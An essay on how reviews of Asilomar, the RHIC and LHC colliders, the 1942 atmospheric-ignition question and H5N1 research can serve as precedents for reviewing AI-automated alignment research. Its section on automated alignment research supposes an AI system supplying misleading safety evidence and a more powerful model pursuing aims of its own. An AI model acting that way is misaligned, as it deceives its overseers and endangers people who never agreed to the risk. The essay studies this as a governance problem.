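# International reviews of single-laboratory experiments with worldwide risk, as precedents for reviewing automated alignment research

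## Which experiments have been reviewed because they might endanger everyone?

A few times since the 1940s, scientists have asked whether one laboratory's experiment could harm people worldwide. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1999 four physicists examined whether a new particle collider on Long Island could destroy the Earth, and in 2003 and 2008 others asked the same about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. In 2012 virologists and health officials argued over experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets.

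All of these cases involved worldwide risk, meaning possible harm from one laboratory's work to people everywhere, most of whom had no say in it. Companies that build AI systems now face a similar decision, because they can hand the research meant to make AI safe to the AI systems themselves. The earlier reviews are among the few precedents for handling it.

### One laboratory decides

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) starts from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an 1868 English case which established that anyone who brings onto their land something likely to do damage if it escapes does so at their own peril. The owner of a reservoir that bursts, for example, must pay for the damage. This liability makes owners careful and compensates their neighbours. It does neither when the risk is "at everyone's peril", as Johnson puts it, with millions of deaths or the loss of the planet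 possible, because no defendant could pay and there might be no plaintiff left to sue.

Control therefore has to come before the experiment, from a regulator or a court injunction. Johnson found very little of either kind of control for American government laboratories. The Department of Energy, which owns the Long Island collider, inherited the right to regulate its own safety from the Atomic Energy Commission. A task force at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian reactors, recommended outside regulation in 1999, partly to remove the conflict of interest, but the effort stalled. Walter Wagner, whose letter to *Scientific American* started public worry about the collider, sued in San Francisco and then in New York. Neither court ruled on whether the risk was acceptable.

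The benefits are also unevenly shared. A collider gives its physicists data, papers and careers, and it gives the host laboratory a reason to exist. Richard Posner, a federal judge who wrote a book on catastrophic risk, observed that every member of the 1999 panel either planned to take part in the experiments or wanted the results for their own theoretical work. The people who knew enough to judge the danger were therefore also the people who most wanted the collider to run, though that doesn't make them dishonest. In a specialised field, it is hard to find anyone who has the knowledge but no stake in the result.

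Everyone else also gains something. The physicist Adrian Kent, who has sharply criticized the collider reviews, grants that basic research might one day lead to a discovery that saves many lives. But that benefit is distant and uncertain, while the laboratory benefits immediately. Virologists who study bird flu can claim a more direct public benefit, which is one reason their case was harder to settle.

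### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The first known case arose in 1942, when about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss an atomic bomb. Edward Teller asked what the explosion would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb heated the air enough to start such fusions, each burning layer might ignite the next until the whole atmosphere had burned. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took a train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. The two men concluded that more experiments were necessary. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, later head of theory at Los Alamos, did a quick calculation and found ignition "incredibly unlikely". He recalled this in a 1991 interview, which Horgan later published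 in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

Teller assigned the fuller calculation to Emil Konopinski. The surviving write-up, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, a year after the first bomb test. It compares energy gains and losses, because a fire in the air can spread only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it. Fusing nitrogen releases energy, and the most energetic outcome yields a magnesium nucleus, a helium nucleus and 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Hot electrons lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape the burning region because air is transparent to them.

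Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger at each uncertain step. For instance, they assumed that nuclei with enough energy to touch would always react and release the maximum energy. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature they considered. Their one worry was that the ratio of loss to gain, which they called the "safety factor", shrank as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 at a little over 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees.

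That margin is thin, but only under conditions no bomb could reach. Bethe (1946), in an article for the public, put the temperature of the air around an atomic bomb at about a million degrees. He also pointed out that the elements in air and water are common in stars, whose centres he put at about 20 million degrees. If the nuclei of these elements reacted readily at any temperature up to that, the stars would already have burned them up. Bethe considered this argument weaker than the calculation, because the temperature inside a star is itself a theoretical result. Half a century later, collider physicists reasoned in much the same way from cosmic rays, the fast particles that constantly strike the Moon and other bodies, and met much the same difficulty.

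The conclusion of the 1946 analysis has held up, although the analysis expressed less certainty than Bethe did. It mentioned a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way, and called further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s, physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a purpose-built accelerator to measure the fusion rates and found fusion less likely than Teller's group had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke note that, for security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements were wanted. The results confirmed the theory several years after the explosion they would have been needed for.

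### Compton's three in a million

The episode is famous mainly for a number in the novelist Pearl Buck's 1959 magazine account of a conversation with Compton. According to the passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and calculation put it slightly lower.

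Bethe rejected this in 1976. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote, adding that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no probability estimate in the Los Alamos analysis, nor any result from which one could be calculated. In 2000 Kent asked Bethe about Compton's figure through an intermediary. Bethe replied that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large.

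Kent thinks Compton did give Buck the figure, since Compton never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with the human race. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* adds that Compton lived for another three years and was still lecturing in the last month of his life. Bethe's 1991 recollection that Compton had never seen the calculations and had gone on worrying fits Kent's view better than Bethe's 1976 reply does. Compton probably did give Buck the figure, but had no basis for it. Horgan misquotes it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

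Compton's number is therefore worthless as an estimate, but it is more interesting as a limit, because it is the only documented attempt by anyone on the project to say how much risk would have been too much. AI Impacts multiplies it by the 1945 world population of about 2.3 billion and gets about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton may have thought that risk acceptable in a war against Nazi Germany. The people at risk had no say, because wartime secrecy kept the question from them until after the test. People were discussing the danger openly by early 1946, but Compton's limit did not appear in print until 1959.

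### The main reviews

At least one peacetime review was also secret. In the 1970s physicists at Berkeley began colliding atomic nuclei in an accelerator called the Bevalac, and some of them wondered whether the collisions might compress nuclear matter into a denser, more stable form that would sink into the Earth and consume it. Kapusta, who was a graduate student there at the time, describes the review in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008). A committee met in private, reported to a manager who was one of its own members, and in May 1979 produced a single page in favour of going ahead. Experiments with light nuclei had already been running for about five years, but the upgrade to heavy nuclei such as uranium, which caused more concern, was still to come. When Kapusta later asked the laboratory for a copy of the page, its director's office could find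 no record of it.

The reviews in the table below left far more written records. A strangelet is a hypothetical small lump of matter containing strange quarks, which some people feared could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. RHIC is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island.

| Review | Who convened it | Question | Who took part | Power to forbid the work |
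|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences under the biochemist Paul Berg | Should a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments end, and on what terms? | Mostly biologists, American and foreign, with some lawyers and officials; the organisers also invited twelve journalists | None. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then made guidelines a condition of its funding |
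| RHIC, 1999 | The director of Brookhaven | Could collisions create a black hole, a dangerous strangelet, or a collapse of empty space into another state? | Four physicists, from MIT, Yale and the Institute for Advanced Study | None. The panel advised the director |
| LHC, 2003 | CERN, the European intergovernmental laboratory | Could the new collider produce anything dangerous? | Six physicists, most of them from outside CERN | None. The group advised CERN |
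| LHC, 2008 | CERN | Did the 2003 conclusion survive newer theory and data? | Five physicists, four of them at CERN | None. CERN's governing council could have stopped the machine |
| H5N1, 2012 | The World Health Organization (WHO) | What should happen to two unpublished papers, and to a pause in the research? | Influenza researchers, including the leaders of both studies, with people from journals, funders and health agencies | None. The WHO can advise, but cannot ban research |

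People often call these reviews international, but they were international in very different senses. Asilomar had foreign guests, but an American academy ran it and an American funding agency issued the rules that followed. The RHIC panel was entirely American, although three physicists published a parallel analysis from CERN. CERN's own reviews were international in the sense that its member states jointly owned the machine under review. Only the WHO could claim to speak for nearly all countries, including those with no laboratory in the dispute, but it could not enforce what its meeting recommended.

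As the last column shows, none of these groups could forbid anything. Some of the bodies behind them could. Brookhaven's director and CERN's council could each have delayed the start of their machines, but these bodies had paid for the machines or had to run them. The NIH came closest to being an outside authority, but it had leverage only over the laboratories that took its money.

The reviewers also did not always say how much risk would be too much. In the revised version of *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues state that they do not attempt to decide on an acceptable upper limit. It was reasonable for a panel of physicists to decline to set one, but no other body was responsible for doing so. As Kent complained, theoretical physicists and administrators in practice set the criteria without involving risk specialists or representatives of the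 public.

### Automated alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems safe and faithful to what people intend. It is automated when AI systems propose most of the ideas, write most of the code, run most of the experiments and draft most of the conclusions, while human researchers set the goals and check what they can. Suppose such a system reports that a new training method reliably stops models from deceiving their users. The company running it then has to decide whether to believe the result and train a much more powerful model relying on it.

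That decision resembles the earlier ones. One company makes it and gets the speed and the revenue. If the result is wrong and the powerful model turns out to pursue aims of its own, the damage may reach a great many people who have never used the company's products.

These precedents fit automated alignment research imperfectly. A modified virus is dangerous in itself if it escapes, whereas mistaken alignment research does harm through what people build while relying on it. In that respect it is more like a collider's safety report than the collider itself. Reviewers also can't work as independently of the machine as a physicist with pencil and paper could, because the AI systems whose trustworthiness is in doubt supply much of the evidence. They have weaker theory to work with, too. Bethe could use well-tested nuclear physics, but AI researchers, as AI Impacts points out, have no agreed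 way to calculate the risk of a catastrophe. In a survey it cites, the median researcher put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction from AI in general at 5 to 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. The biologists of 1975 were in a comparable position. Berg later said that the committee members privately thought there was little or no risk, but that "nobody could say zero risk".

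A past case is a useful precedent if the decision had a similar structure, the outcome is known, and there is a record of the procedure that someone could copy or avoid. Los Alamos does well on the first two conditions but badly on the third, because a few people settled the matter among themselves under wartime secrecy. The long debate over whether to send radio messages to possible alien civilisations, another case that AI Impacts collects, has the right structure but no known outcome, because several conferences failed to agree on rules and nobody knows whether anyone is listening. Asilomar, the two colliders and H5N1 meet all three conditions reasonably well.

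Even where the outcome is known, the Earth's survival is weak evidence of a review's quality. The Earth would also have survived if a careless panel had approved a harmless experiment, and if any panel had missed a real way of destroying the planet, nobody would be left to study its mistake. It is more informative to check the specific claims behind each safety argument against later evidence, as the Oak Ridge measurements made possible for nitrogen.

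## What did the Asilomar conference decide about recombinant DNA, and how?

The biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975 ended a seven-month voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if researchers matched their precautions to the estimated danger, and that a few experiments should wait. The NIH, which paid for much of the research, gave the agreement force.

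### A tumour virus in a gut bacterium

The worry began with one experiment in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, which was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Berg wanted to know whether the virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. Janet Mertz, a graduate student, proposed to put the joined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. If altered bacteria escaped and settled there, they might spread tumour-virus genes from person to person. Yi (2025) dates the start of Mertz's project to December 1970 and the first objections to the following summer.

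Mertz described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and on 28 June 1971 Robert Pollack, who taught there, phoned Berg to object. SV40 could make human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, yet early polio vaccine had accidentally exposed millions of people to it with no visible rise in cancer. That autumn Berg postponed the part of the experiment that involved bacteria. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the fullest account of what followed the call. Fredrickson ran the NIH from 1975 and issued its guidelines, so is not a neutral historian, but the account draws on the conference tapes, archives and interviews.

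One laboratory's restraint mattered less once joining DNA became easy. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's San Francisco laboratory isolated an enzyme that cuts DNA at particular points, and Mertz found that it leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it will join. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford used it to combine two plasmids, small rings of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. Each plasmid carried resistance to a different antibiotic, and the combined ring made *E. coli* resistant to both.

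Boyer described the result in June 1973 at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids. Two researchers from Cambridge asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The discussion took about half an hour on the last morning, and those still present voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences. Singer and Soll (1973) told the Academy's president that some of the new molecules could endanger laboratory workers and the public, and suggested that a committee look into the risk. Their letter appeared in *Science* that September.

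### The letter and the pause

The Academy asked Berg for help, and he brought a small group to MIT for one day in April 1974. By then other laboratories were asking for the plasmids, and according to Time's *Doomsday* some planned the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. "I was really shocked," Berg recalled. The group decided to ask everyone to stop.

Its letter appeared in July 1974 as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). The signatories asked scientists throughout the world to defer two kinds of experiment until someone had assessed the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading:

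- **Type 1** experiments build new plasmids that could give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin genes which they do not already have, or that combine resistances to useful antibiotics in ways unknown in nature.
- **Type 2** experiments join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself, such as a plasmid.

They asked researchers only to "carefully weigh" joining ordinary animal DNA to plasmids, although many animal cells contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses. They proposed no limits on other recombinant DNA work. They also asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that all of this rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

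Seven people had met at MIT, but eleven signed the letter. Cohen learned a day after the meeting that no plasmid specialist had attended. Fearing that the pause would mainly affect plasmid research, he threatened to write a separate letter. Berg invited him to sign the group's letter instead, and later invited Boyer and two more Stanford biologists. This strengthened the letter, because the people best able to do the experiments had now publicly committed to not doing them. The Academy's president also insisted that the group become an official committee, so that the letter would not look like a private appeal.

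Scientists seem to have complied fully with the pause. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed", and Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, agrees. Since nobody was inspecting laboratories, this can only mean that no breach came to light. There is also some direct evidence. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, pledged in writing to stop Type 1 experiments already under way. France's research agency imposed a similar pause through its grant reviews that summer, and Britain's Medical Research Council told its own staff to comply.

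Promises of this kind had failed before. In the early 1970s the NIH shared certain hybrid viruses only with scientists who signed a memorandum on precautions, and Fredrickson reports that a number of them did not follow it. The 1974 pause was easier to keep because it covered two kinds of experiment in a small field, and scientists knew that a meeting would reconsider it within months.

### Who came to Asilomar

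Berg chaired the organising committee and made the final choice of guests. David Baltimore of MIT, Richard Roblin of Harvard, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Sydney Brenner of Cambridge, the only one from outside the United States, worked with him to the end. About 150 people came to the conference centre on the Californian coast for three and a half days, from 24 to 27 February 1975.

Fredrickson's list of participants includes more than fifty people from fifteen countries other than the United States. Most of them worked in western Europe and five came from the Soviet Union, but none came from Africa, Latin America, India or China. Nearly all the conference's participants were biologists or the officials who funded them. Four were lawyers, and only a handful worked for companies.

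Fredrickson names sixteen journalists at the meeting, from publications including *Science* and *Rolling Stone*, though some accounts put the number at twelve. They could attend the sessions and tape them to help with their writing, provided they filed nothing until the meeting was over. This let participants argue in front of the press without seeing their remarks in print during the meeting.

Baltimore told the opening session that the hazards mattered more than the benefits or the biology, and that if the participants could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. The organisers had narrowed the task by leaving biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and critics have attacked that choice ever since.

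### Three working groups

Three working groups reported to the meeting. Richard Novick's group, which covered plasmids and the viruses that infect bacteria, had prepared most thoroughly. It sorted experiments into many classes and proposed precautions for each, and the NIH committee later used its document as a template. Many listeners disliked the proposal. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of gut infection, asked which members of the group had handled organisms that can cause epidemics, and they admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now called for an end to the pause without any such classes, and Singer immediately asked what had changed in six months.

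Aaron Shatkin's group, which covered animal viruses, had misunderstood the timetable and wrote its draft the night before the meeting opened. The one-page draft proposed that most experiments could follow existing National Cancer Institute rules for tumour viruses of moderate risk. Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, refused to sign and argued in a one-page dissent that researchers should wait until someone had developed safer carriers for the viral DNA. A day later the group issued a unanimous statement in favour of both laboratory barriers and weakened organisms, and the conference's final recommendations came close to Lewis's position.

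Donald Brown's group considered DNA from animals and plants. It feared that a transplanted gene might make a bacterium produce a toxin, become more virulent or survive in new places, or that the DNA might enter and alter the cells of an animal or plant. Nobody knew how likely any of this was, and the experiments that might have answered the question were the ones in dispute. The group was most wary of "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher cuts up all of an animal's DNA and puts the mixed fragments into bacteria without knowing what each one contains.

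On the second afternoon, Brenner led a session on biological containment, which offered a way forward. This meant designing bacteria, plasmids and phages that could not survive outside the laboratory. The idea was not new, but it won support. A group of specialists in lambda, a phage that infects *E. coli*, worked late that night and had drafted a design for a safer version by morning.

### The lawyers and the vote

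Lawyers addressed the conference on the third evening. Alexander Capron, from the University of Pennsylvania, said that the public would insist on having a say through government and the law. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University then explained negligence and strict liability, or liability without fault, which *Rylands v. Fletcher* had established for burst reservoirs. He added in passing that the US secretary of labor might end up with final authority over the scientists' experiments. Fredrickson thinks the session made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The organisers stayed up that night drafting a statement.

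Each participant had a copy of the draft statement when the last session began at 8.30 on Thursday morning, with a noon deadline. Berg hoped to avoid formal ballots, but Brenner pressed for a show of hands on the proposal that work should proceed with safeguards and that "the pause is over". An overwhelming majority approved it. Participants argued over the details until the lunch bell, when Berg asked who would accept the whole text as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that the wording was still not settled.

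Witnesses counted four or five hands against. Those opposed were Cohen, Watson, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and, by their own later accounts, Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky. Watson and Lederberg, at least, objected to restrictions, not to resuming work. Lederberg had warned against recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". People agreed less than the lopsided vote suggests. Anderson, one of the meeting's harshest critics, voted in favour and later explained, "I hadn't had time to consider all the issues". The organisers wrote the final version over the following weeks, and the Academy approved it on 20 May.

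### Matching the barriers to the danger

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles. Researchers should make containment part of an experiment's design, and the effectiveness of the containment "should match, as closely as possible, the estimated risk". Estimates of risk would be "difficult and intuitive at first", so the precautions should start strict and change as knowledge improved.

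Physical containment, meaning the laboratory barriers and procedures that keep an organism in, came in four levels. Each level adds to the one before.

| Level | Main precautions | Work assigned to it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that creates a fine spray | Joining DNA from harmless bacteria that do not normally exchange genes; DNA from cold-blooded animals, using the safest available host |
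| Moderate | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure kept low so that leaks flow inward; usually a weakened host | DNA from animal viruses, birds and mammals |
| High | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of waste and exhaust air, a rigorously tested weakened host | The more dangerous work with disease-causing organisms |

Biological containment was meant to work alongside these barriers, using bacteria too delicate to live in natural surroundings and plasmids or phages that could grow only in those bacteria. Berg and colleagues expected it to limit spread more than any other measure, and thought it could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". The two methods also fail for different reasons, so if a careless worker carries a weakened organism through an airlock on a sleeve, it should still die outside the laboratory. The organisers insisted that researchers test the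 weakened organisms before relying on them.

The conference decided that three kinds of experiment should be deferred, whatever the precautions: cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of any culture that could make a harmful product.

Suppose a researcher wants to run a shotgun experiment on a chicken, putting fragments of all its DNA into *E. coli*. The summary statement called for a moderate-risk laboratory and a host and carrier shown to grow poorly outside it, on the grounds that the DNA of warm-blooded animals is more likely than that of other animals or plants to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. In February 1975 such organisms were still under development, so the meeting in effect paused the experiment. The 1974 letter had asked only for careful thought before experiments like this one.

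### How the NIH gave the agreement force

The NIH had set up the advisory committee that the 1974 letter requested, and by Fredrickson's account the committee met the day after the conference closed. It immediately adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The committee then worked through three versions of a more detailed text. Most people who wrote in about an early draft thought it was too lax.

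Eight of the committee's fourteen members in July 1976 had been at Asilomar, including Szybalski, who had voted against the statement. One member, a professor of public affairs, came from outside science and medicine. Before deciding, Fredrickson also consulted a second committee that included advisers on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment.

The guidelines came out on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than Asilomar's recommendations, as NIH (1976) acknowledged in announcing them. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, explains the system. Physical containment ran from P1, which meant standard good practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory. For *E. coli*, biological containment had three levels:

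- **EK1** was the ordinary laboratory strain, K12, with existing plasmids or phages. K12 does not usually settle in a healthy gut.
- **EK2** was a genetically weakened version. Laboratory tests had to show that a marker gene on the plasmid or phage survived outside special conditions no more than once in 100 million cases.
- **EK3** was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including humans or other primates.

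The EK2 threshold is the closest thing in the guidelines to a limit on acceptable risk. It limits how often the altered DNA survives, which a laboratory can measure. It does not limit the chance that the DNA would harm anyone, which nobody knew how to estimate.

Under these rules, the required containment fell as the researcher learned more about the DNA. The shotgun experiment with chicken DNA needed P3 and EK2. If the researcher first purified one fragment to 99 per cent and showed that it contained no harmful genes, either barrier could drop one level, to P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1. Once the researcher had isolated bacteria carrying a single fragment and shown by thorough study that it was harmless, P2 and EK1 were enough.

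Experiments with monkey DNA required stricter containment, either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2, because monkey DNA was more likely to contain viruses that infect people. By January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so these experiments could go ahead only in the few P4 laboratories.

The guidelines also prohibited some experiments for the time being. They kept Asilomar's three categories and added the deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment, as well as work likely to make plant diseases more severe or widespread. They also forbade giving microbes a drug resistance not known to arise in them naturally, if this could undermine treatment. The scientists at Asilomar had been willing to allow some of these drug-resistance experiments in a secure laboratory.

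Enforcement relied on the existing grant process. Grant applicants had to estimate the hazards and state their precautions, and the application had to include certification that suitable facilities and training were available. According to Singer, the scientists who judged each proposal's merit would also check these safety claims, and would refer disagreements they could not settle to the advisory committee or the NIH office for recombinant DNA. Universities had to set up biohazard committees to inspect equipment and facilities. A laboratory that ignored these requirements risked losing its funding, which was a more immediate threat to most university biologists than a lawsuit.

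At first the guidelines applied only to work that the NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). They never became law, but other federal agencies agreed to require the researchers they funded to follow them. By January 1977 these agencies included the National Science Foundation, NASA and the Department of Defense. The guidelines still did not apply to companies using their own money, though Singer expected most to comply voluntarily.

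### Britain and the rest of Europe

Britain had begun its own review before Asilomar. A working party under Lord Ashby reported to Parliament in January 1975, and Hansard (1975) records its conclusion that the work should continue, under rigorous safeguards, because of its great benefits. A second working party, under Sir Robert Williams, then wrote a code of practice and recommended that laboratories begin experiments only with the agreement of a central advisory group.

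The British government accepted the general principles of the Williams report in August 1976. According to Hansard (1976), the scheme would be voluntary at first, but the working party also wanted regulations under the Health and Safety at Work Act to make laboratories notify an advisory group before starting experiments. Notification later became compulsory. Because the requirement was part of workplace safety law, it could cover companies that had never applied for a research grant, which the NIH could not regulate. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group that ministers announced in December 1976 also had a different membership, which included people from two companies, Beechams and ICI. Hansard records a promise to add members representing employees.

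The two countries' technical rules were broadly similar, although Singer found it difficult to compare them exactly. The British definitions of laboratory levels were somewhat stricter at the lower levels and apparently looser at the highest. Britain banned no experiment outright, and its advisory group considered each proposal.

France assigned the ethical questions to one committee and the safety limits to another, which used the Asilomar recommendations. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025), in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, argue that the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), an international body of scientists, played a key role in making guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. EMBO's motives were mixed. The organisation's own history describes its former director, John Tooze, as worried that unwarranted fear would lead to regulations that made the research all but impossible,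 and many of those who set up its advisory group wanted to do the experiments themselves.

In the 1970s no international body adopted a single binding set of rules. The NIH sent its guidelines to foreign embassies and briefed the WHO, and other governments made their own choices. Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, traced the process through some 32 states and found that many borrowed the American or British safeguards and modified them. In December 1978 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have bound member states. It later replaced the proposal with a non-binding recommendation, explaining that the directive had reflected the worries and uncertainty at the time about how serious the risks were (European Commission, 1980). Fredrickson mentions drafts of the binding directives that the European Community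 adopted in 1990, which covered the contained use and deliberate release of genetically modified organisms.

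## Was Asilomar right about the danger, and what did it leave out?

The harms that the biologists at Asilomar feared have not appeared. By 1983 researchers in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant DNA clones, and nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Talbot was an NIH official, but later experience supports the claim. Cambridge Day (2026), a Massachusetts newspaper, reports no known public health crisis linked to the work there or anywhere else.

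A clean safety record doesn't prove there was no danger, because strict rules kept the most worrying experiments out of most laboratories in the early years, and a rare accident might not have happened yet. Studies of the specific hazards people feared are better evidence.

### Could the bacteria survive or spread disease?

Most of the experiments used K12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*. In June 1977 specialists at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. A typical experiment added one gene or less to a bacterium that already had thousands.

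Where researchers examined survival, altered bacteria lost out to their unaltered relatives unless conditions favoured the foreign gene. Biologists also found that DNA often moves between organisms in nature, so the laboratory combinations were less novel than people had assumed in 1975.

Grace reports that the specially weakened strains proved hardier than people had believed. Their designers had made them dependent on nutrients that are scarce outside the laboratory and sensitive to sunlight and bile acids. Asilomar's organisers had counted on such strains, so they were fortunate that the ordinary strain was harmless.

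The original worry was tumour-virus DNA inside a gut bacterium. NIH researchers tested it with polyoma, a virus that infects mice and can cause tumours in hamsters. They put the viral DNA into weakened *E. coli* and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. Mice that received bacteria carrying a single copy of the viral DNA did not become infected.

A companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), tested the DNA without any bacteria. Injected DNA infected mice, but 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficiently than the whole virus. The typical infective dose by injection was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. Mice that ate microgram quantities, roughly a thousand times as much or more, stayed uninfected. This was reassuring about the risk of a laboratory worker swallowing the material.

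Critics objected to how scientists had planned such tests. A Grist column drawing on the historian Susan Wright quotes the transcript of a planning meeting. One speaker conceded that using known pathogens made more scientific sense but was politically the wrong direction, and the problem was described as "molecular politics, not molecular biology". According to the column, the weakened bacteria still gave some test animals tumours.

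The remarks are damaging because they suggest that scientists chose a test partly for how its result would look, though they don't show that the result was wrong. How much the tumours matter depends on how the animals received the material, since Israel and colleagues found a large difference between injection and feeding. But a reassuring result for one mouse virus could not settle the question for toxin genes or the most dangerous pathogens.

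### How the rules came down

The NIH issued its first major revision of the guidelines in December 1978, two and a half years after the original. It lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted those it considered least hazardous. It then changed the rules about every three months, almost always to loosen them. By January 1980 nearly all experiments needed only the lowest level of precaution, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

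The procedure for these changes was more open than the one that had produced the rules. Anyone could propose a revision. The NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before its advisory committee discussed it in public. The committee then voted, and a responsible official made the decision. The committee grew to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to know about fields such as law, public attitudes, public health or the environment. Each university's biosafety committee had to include at least two people from outside the university.

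The NIH did not propose a formal plan for assessing the risks until April 1979, four months after the first big relaxation. Talbot says that risk experiments supplied part of the scientific support for the changes, but expert judgement about K12 clearly supplied much of it.

By 1981 the rules required so little reporting that the Office of Technology Assessment's *Regulation of Genetic Engineering*, written for the US Congress, described federal monitoring as virtually abolished. Distillations says the guidelines stopped being mandatory that year. This seems to be an error, since Talbot, writing from inside the NIH in 1983, describes them as still mandatory for institutions that received NIH funding.

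### Was the caution a mistake?

In 1977 James Watson called the affair "hopelessly overblown" and compared it to the American rush to build fallout shelters in the early 1960s. When a television interviewer asked Paul Berg in March of that year whether he had regrets, Berg said that speaking out had been right "in that time and place", but that he didn't know what he would do if he had to choose again.

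In February 1978 Berg drafted a public letter revising the 1974 letter. More than 250 studies had given no indication of harm, and the draft called the earlier fears exaggerated. It also opposed special legislation while Congress was still considering how to regulate the research. Nathans (1978), another signatory of the original letter, agreed that it was time to speak publicly and told Berg about a new bill two congressmen had drafted. The letter was therefore partly lobbying, although the change of mind behind it seems genuine. Berg never published it because support for legislation collapsed anyway. Members of Congress had introduced sixteen bills in 1977, and none reached the floor of either house.

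Berg grew prouder of Asilomar with age. "We bungled things," he said. "But we built some sort of edifice." David Baltimore says the organisers all came to think that things would have been much worse if they had not acted.

None of this settles whether they were right to worry in 1975. People can sensibly take precautions against a harm they think unlikely if it would be bad enough, and they aren't proved foolish if it never happens. The organisers also meant their rules to start strict and relax if the news was good. Some of the reassuring evidence, including the polyoma results and much of what biologists learned about natural gene exchange, did not exist when they met.

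Other scientists did have some of this knowledge, though. The bacteriologist Bernard Davis argued from natural selection that organisms with foreign genes would be at a disadvantage outside the laboratory. Specialists in infectious disease knew how hard it is for a bacterium to cause an epidemic. Grace notes that judging the risks often required virology, bacteriology and epidemiology, which most of the participants probably lacked. When such specialists did examine K12, nearly all of them quickly agreed. The pause looks justified on this evidence, but a better choice of experts might have shortened the strict period that followed.

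The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, published Grace's study of Asilomar to learn what the conference could teach people preparing for risks from AI. Grace concludes that the dangers were "close to non-existent", and found that scientists still disagreed in 2015 about whether their predecessors should have known better. In that sense the conference did not avert anything. It did achieve its immediate aims and improve laboratory safety generally, at a time when newcomers from other fields were handling microbes in ways that shocked experienced bacteriologists.

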